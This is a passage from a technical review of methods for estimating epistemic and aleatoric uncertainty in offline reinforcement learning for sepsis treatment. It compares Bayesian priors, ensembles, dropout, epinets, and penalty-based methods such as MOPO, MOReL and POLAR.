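The list v contains the value of each state, r contains the rewards, and T contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. A similar equation gives the variance of the return within each draw. The variance of v across draws is the epistemic part, and the average of the variances within draws is the aleatoric part.

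This method detects gaps in later steps, which a count misses. In the earlier example, the risky action led to the severe state half the time. If the policy leaves severe patients untreated, the standard deviation of 0.29 for that choice gives the risky action a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.29, or about 0.14.

Valdettaro and Faisal tested the method on a small grid where a program had to reach a goal while random pushes drove it towards a cliff. Epistemic uncertainty shrank as they added data, and aleatoric uncertainty was higher when the pushes were more frequent. They also generated random decision problems with five states and five actions, 250 for each amount of data. When data were scarce, choosing the policy with the best average value over the posterior worked better than treating the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities.

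Valdettaro and Faisal then applied it to the AI Clinician's model of sepsis, which has 752 states, and found that the choice of prior mattered a lot. With α = 1, every action starts with 752 imaginary records. If five real patients all moved to the same next state, that state would get a probability of only 6/757, less than 1%. They instead chose the α that best fitted the data, 0.072. This still amounts to 54 imaginary records, so about 91% of the probability would go to next states that none of the five patients reached.

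Such a prior makes rarely tried treatments look good for patients in a bad state. A treatment that failed in all of its few recorded cases can get a higher value than one that was tried often and occasionally worked, because the imaginary records include recoveries. Valdettaro and Faisal found a state where this had happened. To prevent it, they allowed only next states that appear in the records, plus death. After the same five records, the observed state would get a probability of 6/7 and death 1/7.

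With this harsher prior, their policy raised estimated survival by about 2.1% on average across states compared with the policy based on recorded frequencies, and by 17.8% in one state. Both figures come from the model, so they don't measure a benefit to patients. Large problems also require a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of states.

### How much one group's outcomes reveal about another's

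The additive model gives a very different picture of the same gap. Its prediction of 0.41 combines three recorded survival rates, so the variance of the prediction is the sum of theirs:

0.95 × 0.05 / 800 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100 = 0.0030

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.055. For treated severe patients, whose survival is in the records, it is 0.049, so the standard error is only slightly larger for the group with no patients. The true rate in that group, 0.15, is almost five standard errors below the model's prediction. With a million patients, the standard error would shrink to 0.0017, but the wrong prediction would stay the same.

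Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use Bayesian linear regression to check other methods, because its uncertainty has an exact formula:

Cov = (XᵀX / σ² + I / λ)⁻¹

Cov describes the uncertainty about the model's coefficients. X has one row for each record, σ² is the chance variance in the outcome, and λ is the prior variance of each coefficient. For a given σ², the formula doesn't include the outcomes, so the uncertainty stays the same even if they don't fit the model. The uncertainty depends only on which kinds of patient the records contain and which coefficients the programmer included.

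Suppose we add a coefficient to the additive model that applies only to untreated severe patients. The records contain no such patients, so the coefficient's posterior is the same as its prior. If the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.30, the prediction for these patients is still 0.41, but its standard deviation rises from 0.055 to about 0.31. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the prior, which the programmer chose before seeing any data.

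A Gaussian process lets the programmer set how much one patient's outcome affects the prediction for another. It uses the records and a kernel, a formula for how closely two outcomes should be related given the patients' measurements and treatments, to compute an average and a standard deviation for any new case. Suppose the kernel gives the survival rates of two groups a correlation of ρ. Even unlimited records from one group leave a fraction 1 − ρ² of the prior variance in the other. With a correlation of 0.9, this is 19% of the variance, or 44% of the standard deviation. With common kernels, the correlation fades as cases become less similar, so the uncertainty far from any data returns to its prior level.

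The additive model effectively assumes that the effect of treatment carries over completely from mild to severe patients, while the separate uniform priors assume that nothing carries over. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty always depends on an assumption of this kind. Records that include no untreated severe patients can't show which assumption is right, so the choice has to be based on medical knowledge or other data.

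### Resampling and ensembles of networks

Bootstrap resampling estimates uncertainty without an explicit prior. The program draws several new data sets from the records, each the same size as the original. It samples with replacement, so some patients appear several times in a data set and others not at all. It then trains a model on each data set and measures how much the models' predictions differ. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a substitute for an explicit probability model.

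The bootstrap can fail completely where there are no data. Resampling the invented records never produces an untreated severe patient. A table whose entries start at zero would give that group a value of zero in every resample, with no spread. Osband and colleagues also object that the bootstrap has no source of uncertainty apart from the observed data.

Neural networks trained on identical records can differ because training starts from random weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training five networks this way. They also tried bootstrap samples, but these made the results worse. Each sample contains on average only 63% of the distinct records, and networks usually do better with more data.

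Each of the five networks predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² due to chance. The combined variance is the average of the five σ² values (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the five μ values (the epistemic part). In a test with 20 points scattered around a curve, combining several networks helped most far from the points. But training does not require the networks to differ there. Any difference comes from how their random starting weights happen to affect the extrapolation.

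Learning from the Bellman equation can also lose uncertainty. Suppose one state always leads to a second state, with no reward in between. The two have the same value, so their values should be equally uncertain. Osband and colleagues prove that a common training method loses this uncertainty. If the method uses squared error to fit a distribution for the first state's value to independent draws of the second state's value, the best fit has a standard deviation of zero. An ensemble can preserve the uncertainty if each network learns from its own estimate of the second state's value.

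### Dropout

Dropout needs only one network. During training, the program switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step, which helps prevent overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) proposed doing the same when the network makes predictions. The program runs the same patient's data through the network several times, with different units off each time, and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. The paper justified this by showing a mathematical link between dropout and Gaussian processes.

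Dropout takes little compute, but the spread of its predictions doesn't shrink as it should with more data. Osband and colleagues prove that copying every record any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. With a fixed dropout rate, the spread is therefore the same for 40 survivors among 100 patients as for 40,000 among 100,000. Later versions that adjust the rate to the data reduce this problem.

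An experiment in *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows* (2023), which classified points drawn from five clusters, fits this result. With little data, dropout was highly confident everywhere except at the boundaries between classes, while Bayesian networks were uncertain in most areas, especially where there were few points. With more data, the Bayesian networks gradually became more certain, but the uncertainty from dropout did not fall.

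The dropout rate also affects the scale of the estimate. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses uncertainty to decide when to stop simulating a robot's future movements. It compares the variance across ten dropout passes with that across five network outputs, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. For one four-legged robot, the cut-off for stopping was 0.083 with a dropout rate of 0.1, and 0.385 with a rate of 0.8. A hospital would need to recalibrate a cut-off from one such network before using it with another.

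### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each of its weights instead of a single number. Training combines a prior with the records to produce a posterior over the weights. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of weights from the posterior and compares their outputs. Where data are missing, many sets of weights fit the records equally well, so their predictions should vary widely.

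Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for large networks, and a prior on the weights that looks reasonable can imply absurd predictions. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) gives the example of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units. If every weight has a standard normal prior, the prior standard deviation of the output is about 1,000, even though outcomes are usually scaled to a standard deviation of about 1.

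Practical methods replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution. The common mean-field method treats all the weights as independent. According to *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), estimated uncertainty should be high both far from the data and in the gaps between clusters of data, and the mean-field method can fail badly in those gaps.

Foong and colleagues proved why this happens in networks with one hidden layer. On certain lines between two points, the mean-field variance can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends. If the variance is 0.01 at each end, it is at most 0.02 anywhere between them, however wide the gap. With dropout that leaves the inputs intact, the variance on any line between two points can't exceed the larger of the two end values. Better training can't remove either limit. When they used near-exact methods on the same kind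 of network, the uncertainty was much larger between two clusters of data than at the clusters, so the problem came from the approximation.

This could matter if doctors give low and high doses of a drug but rarely anything in between. It applies less to the sickest patients, who usually fall outside the range of the data rather than between two well-recorded groups.

Deeper networks can overcome this limit. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous pattern of uncertainty, but in their experiments training still often failed to find a good one. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more encouraging result, in which a mean-field network with three layers showed considerable uncertainty between clusters, although less than near-exact sampling did.

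### Random priors and epistemic neural networks

Osband and colleagues solve the bootstrap's problem with empty regions by giving each network in an ensemble a second, fixed network with random weights. Each prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network until the sum fits the records. The predictions therefore agree where there are records but usually differ where there are none, because nothing there corrects for the differences between the fixed networks. Osband and colleagues also prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, a version of this procedure draws exactly from the Bayesian posterior.

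A large ensemble is expensive, since every member is a complete network. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, get a similar effect from a small addition to a single network, which they call an epinet:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_L(x, z) + σ_P(x, z)

Here x is the input, such as a patient's state, μ is an ordinary network, and the index z is a list of random numbers. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the program draws many values of z for the same patient and measures the spread of the outputs. Of the two small networks, σ_L learns from the data, while σ_P is random and fixed. For inputs unlike those in the records, σ_P keeps the outputs spread out, by an amount that depends on the scale the designer chose for it.

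Osband and colleagues compare methods by testing their predictions about several cases at once. Suppose a network gives each of two similar patients a 50% chance of survival. If the uncertainty is pure chance, the probability that both survive is 25%. If the treatment either always works or never does, and we don't know which, that probability is 50%. The prediction for each patient is the same in both situations, so only the joint prediction shows which kind of uncertainty it is.

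On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it had fewer parameters than two of them. Adding the epinet hardly changed the network's accuracy on single photographs. In a separate test on synthetic data, all the methods made about equally good single predictions after tuning. Accuracy on single predictions is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a network's uncertainty estimates.

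### Cheaper ensembles and structured estimates

Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the cost by letting the members of an ensemble share most of their weights. Each layer has one shared table of weights W, and member k adjusts it with two short lists of numbers, v_k and s_k:

W_k = W ∘ (v_k s_kᵀ)

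The symbol ∘ means that corresponding entries are multiplied. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate networks need 655,360 weights, while ten members of the shared network need 70,656. In a simple test, Nguyen and colleagues trained the network on a wavy curve between −7 and 7, and the members' predictions gradually moved apart outside that range.

They also used the lowest of the members' values to learn policies from recorded data on simulated robots. Across 15 data sets, the average score was 83.6, compared with 74.4 for the best earlier method they tested, and training on one data set was almost six times as fast. But the score depended heavily on the number of members, and a hospital couldn't find the right number by trial and error. On one walking task, the score was 0.19 with two members, 112.8 with ten and 0.4 with twenty.

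*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) accounts for how the errors for different actions are related. Suppose one network predicts values of 0.8 and 0.4 for two treatments, and another predicts 0.4 and 0.8. Taking the lowest value of each treatment separately gives 0.4 for both, although neither network predicts that. A policy that chooses each treatment half the time would then be valued at 0.4, when both networks' predictions give it 0.6. Chenreddy and Delage instead describe the plausible values of all the actions together, for example with an ellipsoid around their average that covers 90% of the networks' predictions. They can also compute the ellipsoid directly from an epinet, without a full ensemble.

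This helped most when data were scarce. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a good reference policy gets 100. In a simulated moon-landing task with 1,000 recorded steps, the separate minimum scored 69, while the ellipsoids from an ensemble and from an epinet both scored 97. With 100,000 steps the gap was smaller, with scores of 98 for the separate minimum, 104 for the ensemble and 106 for the epinet. On a simpler task, balancing a pole, the methods scored between 74 and 79 with 1,000 steps and all reached 100 with 100,000.

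Chenreddy and Delage also varied how cautious the data-collecting policy was, because a cautious policy, like a doctor, avoids some actions. In the landing task, the ensemble version of the ellipsoid averaged 103 with data from a risk-seeking policy and 99 with data from a cautious one. But the collecting policy also took a random action 10% of the time, so the data included some actions it would normally avoid, a safeguard that hospital records lack.

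### Mapping the two uncertainties for sepsis

Festor and colleagues tried to give doctors separate figures for the two kinds of uncertainty in sepsis treatment. Their networks predict a set of quantiles of the return, such as the value that a tenth of patients would fall below. Such a distribution mostly describes chance. As Osband and colleagues pointed out in 2018, after many tosses of a fair coin it still has half its weight on heads and half on tails, even though we then know the coin's bias almost exactly. Festor and colleagues therefore also compared different plausible networks:

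σ²_epistemic = E_i[Var_θ(y_i)]

σ²_aleatoric = Var_i[E_θ(y_i)]

Here y_i is the prediction for quantile i, and θ stands for the weights of one plausible network. The epistemic estimate is the variance of each quantile's prediction across networks, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric estimate is the variance over the quantiles after each quantile's prediction has been averaged across networks.

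The formulas of Festor and colleagues split the variance slightly differently from the earlier formula, because they also include disagreement about the spread of outcomes in the epistemic part. If one network predicts returns of −1 and 1 and another predicts −3 and 3, both average 0, so the earlier formula gives an epistemic variance of 0 and an aleatoric variance of 5. The formulas of Festor and colleagues give 1 and 4.

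They first mapped uncertainty in simple grids. In one grid, they kept only 1% of the experience from the central square, and epistemic uncertainty was high there. In another, wind pushed the program off a cliff 20% of the time, and aleatoric uncertainty was higher in squares where the wind had more chances to push it off.

Festor and colleagues then trained the networks on the AI Clinician's version of sepsis. Both uncertainties varied from state to state. The most visited states mostly had low epistemic uncertainty, and high values appeared only in less visited states. They described the visits as coming from the hospital records, but in the caption of their plot they attributed them to simulated courses of treatment under the learned policy. They did not test whether the program's advice was worse where the epistemic uncertainty was high.

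Valdettaro and Faisal later found a serious problem with the epistemic uncertainty estimate. They applied the method to their grid, which has 80 possible transitions, with different amounts of data. The uncertainty was always low by the end of training, even with only 25 recorded transitions. The networks were learning from a model built on the recorded frequencies, which the method treated as the true ones. With enough training, the networks come to agree about that model, however few records it is based on. The sepsis map may therefore show where the networks had little training, which isn't necessarily where the hospital had few patients.

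When Valdettaro and Faisal rewarded only survival in the sepsis model, the aleatoric variance was close to v(1 − v), where v is the estimated chance of survival. A doctor who already knew v would therefore learn almost nothing more from the variance.

Valdettaro and Faisal varied the amount of data, a simple check that any estimator should pass. *SEVI* (2026) reports a similar check for a robot that plugs in USB connectors. The developers trained the safety estimator on 10%, 50% or all of 200 recorded attempts from one region where the robot tended to fail. Epistemic uncertainty on 50 other attempts fell steadily as the training data increased. This is good evidence that the estimator works for rare states, but it doesn't test actions that nobody tried.

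## Penalising uncertain predictions in a learned model of the patient

### Planning in a simulator built from records

In model-based learning, a program first fits a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Here, the next state is the patient's measurements four hours later. The program then uses the model as a simulator. It starts from a recorded patient, follows the current policy, adds up the predicted rewards, and adjusts the policy to raise the total.

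Learning a model of the patient makes fuller use of the records because, as Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO*, every recorded step helps to train the model, even when rewards are rare. A sepsis patient with 18 recorded blocks has only one final outcome but 17 observed changes from one block to the next. Training is also more stable, because the model learns from recorded next states rather than from its own estimates of value.

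As Riachi and colleagues warned, planning can exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suppose it wrongly predicts that blood pressure recovers in severely ill patients who get no vasopressors. Simulated patients then do well without treatment, so the policy shifts towards withholding it.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, saw this with simulated robots. They fitted a model to a million recorded steps, improved a policy inside it without any safeguard, and measured how well each version actually controlled the robot. For three of the four robots, performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of planning. Stopping earlier would have helped, but a hospital that can't test the policy wouldn't know when to stop.

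### The experiment behind the 2021 proposal

Riachi and colleagues based their suggestion on work by Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, who added a penalty for uncertainty to the planning objective. Their model is a Bayesian neural network with an extra random input:

s′ = f(s, a, z; W) + ε

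W stands for the network's weights, and ε is ordinary noise. The latent variable z is a random number, drawn anew at each step, that represents influences missing from the data. It lets the network model a dose after which half the patients recover and half collapse. Without z, the network could predict only one typical outcome with some scatter around it.

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the law of total variance, the program simulates many courses with each of several sets of weights. It then looks for the policy that minimises:

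J = E[C] + Σₜ √(β_e² · Var_e(cₜ) + β_a² · Var_a(cₜ))

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, and C is the total cost. Var_e and Var_a are the epistemic and aleatoric parts of each cost's variance, and β_e and β_a set how much each part counts. Since each simulated course keeps the same model weights throughout, an error at an early step also affects the later costs.

Suppose half of the weight sets predict a cost of 2 for an action and half predict 6. The average is 4 and the epistemic standard deviation is 2. Every set predicts a cost of 5 for a second action. Without a penalty, the program chooses the first action. With β_e = 1 and β_a = 0, the first action scores 4 + 2 = 6, so the program chooses the second.

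Depeweg and colleagues tested this on the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant with three settings: velocity, gain and shift. The policy that collected the data changed the settings at random but pushed velocity and gain back whenever they left the range from 40 to 60, on a scale from 0 to 100, so the 30,000 recorded steps lacked large parts of the state space. To train each new policy, the program simulated 1,250 courses of 100 steps from each starting state, using 50 sets of weights with 25 courses each.

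The policy trained without a penalty had high costs in the actual plant, and the gap between predicted and actual costs widened after step 20. With β_e = 4 and β_a = 0, predicted and actual average costs were similar, and the actual cost was lower than without a penalty. Raising β_e above 4 reduced the prediction error but increased the average cost. Depeweg and colleagues plotted these costs but did not tabulate them.

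Penalising epistemic uncertainty alone gave the best trade-offs between cost and prediction error. Adding an aleatoric penalty made performance worse. A simpler penalty, based on how far each simulated state was from the nearest group of recorded states, also reduced the prediction error but resulted in a higher cost.

The result differed in a second test, on a wind turbine simulator with about 5,000 recorded steps, where the best policies had an aleatoric weight of 7.5. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the noisiest states are those where turbulence strongly affects the average cost, so a policy that avoids noise also avoids high-cost states.

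An earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), used only the epistemic penalty, with weights from 0 to 5. This penalty gave better trade-offs on the industrial benchmark than a penalty on the total variation in cost. Here too, larger weights raised the cost but brought predictions closer to actual performance.

The method depends on how the network is trained. The training method that Depeweg and colleagues chose split the two uncertainties in a similar way to a much slower, near-exact method. With variational Bayes, a common alternative, the latent variable absorbed most of the uncertainty and the epistemic part vanished, so the β_e penalty would have almost no effect. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that a network trained with a standard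 mean-field method reproduced its training data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately.

### How industrial control differs from medicine

The plant's data came from random adjustments, so similar states were followed by many different actions, and no hidden factor influenced the choice. But doctors choose treatments according to the patient's condition. The latent variable z doesn't correct for this, because the model draws it independently of the action. It can represent an unrecorded influence on the outcome, but not an unrecorded reason for choosing the treatment.

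A plant can also stay in the range its operators know well, and the penalty encourages a policy to keep it there. But patients may already be in severe shock when they reach intensive care. The penalty does little to guide their treatment if the model's predictions are about equally uncertain for every option.

Depeweg and colleagues could run each finished policy in the actual plant and see whether the weight they had chosen was too high or too low, which a hospital can't do.

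### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu and colleagues developed a method called MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), which changes the reward at every simulated step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is the estimated error of the model for that state and action, and λ is the penalty weight. The program then plans with the reduced reward. The policy can still take an unfamiliar action if the predicted benefit exceeds the penalty, which a strict limit to recorded actions would not allow.

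They proved that with a suitable λ, the penalised return is never higher than the policy's true return, provided that u is at least as large as the model's actual error for every state and action. Under the same assumption, the learned policy π̂ satisfies:

V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2λ · U(π), for every policy π

V is the true return, and U(π) is the total discounted u accumulated by following π in the simulator. If the model is accurate for the patient states and treatments that are common under the doctors' policy, U is small for that policy, and the learned policy should perform almost as well as theirs or better.

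Records alone can't show that u is large enough for an action nobody took. For example, an estimate of u based on the additive model's standard error in the invented records would be far too small, so the guarantee would not apply.

The version of MOPO that Yu and colleagues tested has no such guarantee, as they acknowledge. They trained several networks, each predicting an average next state and the random variation around it. They set u to the largest variation that any network predicted. As an alternative, they tried a penalty based on how much the networks' average predictions differed.

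They tested both penalties on simulated robots. In the first two tasks, the robot had to do what the data-collecting program had been learning to do, and in the other two it had to do something new. Higher returns are better.

| Penalty | Running | Walking | Jumping (new) | Running at an angle (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between networks | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
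| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

The penalty helped most when the robot had to go beyond the recorded behaviour. The figure for jumping without a penalty is uncertain because it varied widely between runs and because an almost identical method, also without a penalty, averaged 2,971.

MOPO did much worse than the best recorded run when the robot had to run at 60 or 90 degrees to the recorded direction. A penalty can discourage the program from taking unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't identify which of them would work.

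Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO on a simulator of HIV treatment, where the policy sets the doses of two drugs. MOPO scored 13,485 on average, compared with 11,709 for an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The recorded courses of treatment averaged 6,747, and the best scored 15,986. These records came from a program that was still learning by trial and error, so they contained far more experimentation than hospital records would.

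### Ending the simulation where models disagree

Kidambi and colleagues use a stricter rule in MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning). They divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the simulated course moves to an absorbing state called HALT, which it can never leave, and the policy receives a large negative reward, −κ, at every step there.

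To decide which pairs are unknown, they train four networks from different random starting weights and measure the largest difference between any two predictions of the next state:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

A pair is unknown if this disagreement exceeds a chosen threshold.

The guarantee for MOReL assumes that the model's predicted probabilities are close to the true ones for every state-action pair labelled known. Under this assumption, a policy's value in the simulator can't be much higher than its true value. Agreement between networks doesn't prove the assumption, because networks trained on the same patients can make the same mistake.

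The possible loss compared with the best policy depends on how soon that policy reaches an unknown pair. If it never does, this part of the loss is zero. Otherwise, the bound on this part is multiplied by the discount factor for each step before the unknown pair. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, the bound is still 0.99¹⁸, or about 83%, of its maximum when the policy reaches an unknown pair at the end of 18 blocks. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the records can do substantially better.

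MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37 on 12 standard sets of robot data, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. MOReL's higher score may not be due to stopping at unknown pairs, since the two methods also used different planning algorithms. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL's simulator as similar to MOPO's with an added rule for early stopping, and notes that programmers can combine features of both.

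The reward in the absorbing state has to be chosen relative to the other rewards. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule but gives the final state a reward of zero. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, this makes an untried treatment as bad as death. But if the rewards are 15 and −15 respectively, the untried treatment again looks better than treating a severe patient in the invented records, which is worth −3.

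### POLAR and the sepsis records

*POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a penalty of this kind to real sepsis records. It learns a dynamic treatment regime, the statisticians' term for a sequence of treatment rules that adapts to the patient. Each rule can use the patient's whole recorded history, h, and each decision point k has its own model of what happens next. Unlike standard reinforcement learning, POLAR therefore doesn't rely on the Markov assumption.

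POLAR first fits these models and calculates an uncertainty Γ for each history and action. It then reduces the estimated reward:

r̃ₖ(h, a) = r̂ₖ(h, a) − cₖ · Γₖ(h, a)

The weight cₖ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy starts by giving every action the same probability. In each round, POLAR estimates the action values in the penalised model and raises the probability of actions with higher values.

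With a Gaussian process as the model, Γ is proportional to the posterior standard deviation of the prediction.

The guarantee limits how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. It assumes that, with high probability, Γ is at least as large as the total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, for every history and action. Zhang and colleagues proved that this assumption holds for certain linear and Gaussian process models, but the proof requires the true process to have the assumed form. The records need to cover only the histories and actions that the best policy would produce.

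This could help with the undertreatment of severe patients. If the best policy treats them and doctors did too, the records cover treatment, and the penalty discourages the untested choice of leaving them untreated. But the guarantee is weak if the best treatment is one that doctors avoided.

For the linear model, the number of patients needed to reach a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the number of decisions. Ignoring other factors, going from 3 decisions to 18 would require about 1,300 (6⁴) times as many patients.

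Zhang and colleagues first tested POLAR on simulated patients with three decisions and two treatments to choose from at each. The simulated doctor chose the better treatment 95%, 75% or 55% of the time. At 95%, where the records contained little about the other treatment, every penalty they tried did better than no penalty at every sample size from 50 to 20,000 patients. At 55%, penalty weights of 0, 5 and 10 did best, while 50 and 100 made the policy too cautious. The weight mattered less as the number of patients grew.

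The 95% setting resembles a hospital in that skilled doctors rarely give some treatments. But in the simulation the rarer treatment was always the worse one, so avoiding it was usually right. The test doesn't show what happens when doctors have overlooked a good treatment. It also didn't include a treatment that was never given, since even at 95% the simulated doctor sometimes chose the alternative.

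For the test on real records, they used the first three decisions for 16,265 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 43 measurements and the usual 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The reward was the negative of the SOFA score. They trained each policy on half the patients and evaluated it on the other half, using 200 random splits.

Penalty weights of 5, 10 and 20 all gave higher estimated values than no penalty. Of these, 20 was the best, and 50 was too high. POLAR also scored higher than MOPO and the other three methods in the comparison. All these values come from off-policy evaluation.

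POLAR's recommended treatments looked plausible. Like doctors, it tended to start with low vasopressor doses and raise them at later decisions. MOPO recommended almost the same mix of treatments at all three decisions. At the first decision, DTR-Q, which has no penalty, recommended vasopressor doses that Zhang and colleagues considered dangerously high.

This is encouraging evidence for the 2021 proposal, but it doesn't settle whether a penalty prevents undertreatment of the sickest patients. Zhang and colleagues compared treatments across all patients at each decision, without separating those with very high SOFA scores. Their reward also measures only organ function over three decisions, and a vasopressor can raise the SOFA score directly.

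### Simulated patients in medDreamer

*medDreamer* (2025) also trains treatment policies in a learned simulator, for sepsis and mechanical ventilation. It reports higher returns than other methods and a considerable fall in estimated mortality. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, medDreamer is designed for records with irregular timing and missing measurements. It first trains the policy on real patient histories and then refines it on a mixture of real and simulated ones.

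The survey mentions no uncertainty penalty on the simulated histories, but its description is too short to rule one out. Without one, the real histories and the limited length of the simulated ones would be the main protection against errors in the simulator. But real histories can't correct a false prediction about a treatment that nobody gave.

Yu and colleagues found little benefit from mixing in a small amount of real data. They trained an unpenalised program on robot data, either with 5% real steps or with simulated steps alone. The version without real steps did better on 6 of 12 data sets. A larger share of real steps might help more, and medDreamer also differs from their program because it first trains on real histories.

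### Choosing the size of the penalty

If the penalty is too small, the degenerate policy remains. With a separate uniform prior for each group, the invented records give severe patients an estimated survival of 0.50 without treatment and 0.40 with it, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.05. The program recommends treatment only if:

0.40 − 0.05λ > 0.50 − 0.29λ

This requires λ to be above about 0.4.

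The necessary weight, λ, depends on how the program estimates uncertainty. The additive model gives almost the same standard error with and without treatment, so λ would have to exceed about 1.7. With a million patients instead of a thousand, both standard errors shrink but the wrong prediction stays the same, so λ would have to exceed about 53. More data can therefore make a penalty with a fixed weight less effective if the model is wrong.

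If the penalty is too large, the program favours whatever doctors did most often. Suppose 60% of 900 patients survived with the usual treatment and 70% of 50 similar patients survived with a rarer one. The standard errors of these survival rates are about 0.016 and 0.065, so with λ above about 2 the program recommends the usual treatment, although the rarer one may save ten more patients in every hundred.

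A large penalty doesn't guarantee that the program will do as well as the experts in its data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the records contain it. In Yu and colleagues' results, for example, MOPO scored 24 on one data set that combined expert and weaker behaviour, while the unpenalised version scored 56 and copying the recorded actions scored 112.

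A penalty at every step can also make a longer life score lower than a quick death. Suppose survival earns 1, death earns 0, and each four-hour block in a rare severe state incurs a penalty of 0.1. A treatment that keeps a patient in that state for 15 blocks, with a 40% chance of survival, is worth 0.40 − 1.5 = −1.1. If the patient dies after one block, the total is −0.1, so training would favour the early death. POLAR's sepsis test avoids this problem because every patient has exactly three decisions. In longer simulations, the designer has to make sure that death always lowers the score more than the accumulated penalties do.

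The weight c required by POLAR's guarantee may be too cautious in practice. The guarantee sets c equal to the largest total reward, positive or negative, that could still follow. With SOFA scores of up to 24, c is 72 at the first decision, 48 at the second and 24 at the third. In the sepsis test, a weight of 50 was already too high.

For most of the robot data, Yu and colleagues tried weights of 1 and 5 and reported the one that performed best on the actual task. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying several weights and choosing one by cross-validation on the records. A hospital could do this, but the comparison is least reliable where records are sparse. Averaging over all patients can also hide a weight that works poorly for the few most severely ill.

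### Why a penalty on chance can harm severe patients

Penalising aleatoric uncertainty may make sense for a wind turbine, where steady operation is valuable in itself. In sepsis, the same penalty can discourage a treatment simply because some patients who receive it survive and others die.

Suppose we know that severe patients survive 40% of the time with treatment and 15% of the time without it. There is no epistemic uncertainty. The standard deviation of the outcome is √(0.40 × 0.60) = 0.49 with treatment and √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.36 without it. Using an aleatoric weight of 4, one of the values that Depeweg and colleagues tried in the industrial plant, the scores are:

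treatment: 0.40 − 4 × 0.49 = −1.56

no treatment: 0.15 − 4 × 0.36 = −1.29

The program withholds a treatment that would save 25 more patients in every hundred, because death without treatment is more predictable than the outcome with treatment. This happens at any penalty weight above about 1.9, and more records would not correct it.

This is a concern for MOPO, because its standard penalty uses the networks' predicted variation, which includes random variation in outcomes. Simulated robots respond almost identically each time, so their predicted variation mainly reflects errors in the model, but in patients much of it may be real variation in how they respond. The version that uses disagreement between the networks' average predictions is safer in this respect, although it did slightly worse on the new robot tasks.

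## Pessimistic values and limits to recorded treatments

A program can also use uncertainty without building a simulator of the patient. A pessimistic program lowers its estimate of the value of each poorly known treatment, so such a treatment has to look much better than a familiar one before the program recommends it. A stricter approach removes rarely used treatments from the options.

### The lower-bound rule

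The basic rule scores each action by its average estimate minus a multiple of its standard deviation:

lower bound = mean − k · standard deviation

The program recommends the action with the highest lower bound, and a larger k makes it more cautious. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this idea to a series of decisions. Their algorithm starts at the last decision and works backwards:

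Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Ê[V̂(s′)] − Γ(s, a)

Here r̂ is the reward and Ê is the average over the next states, both estimated from the records. V̂(s′) is the highest pessimistic value at the next decision. Γ is an allowance for error, such as k standard deviations. Rewards in this setting are never negative, so the algorithm raises any negative value to zero.

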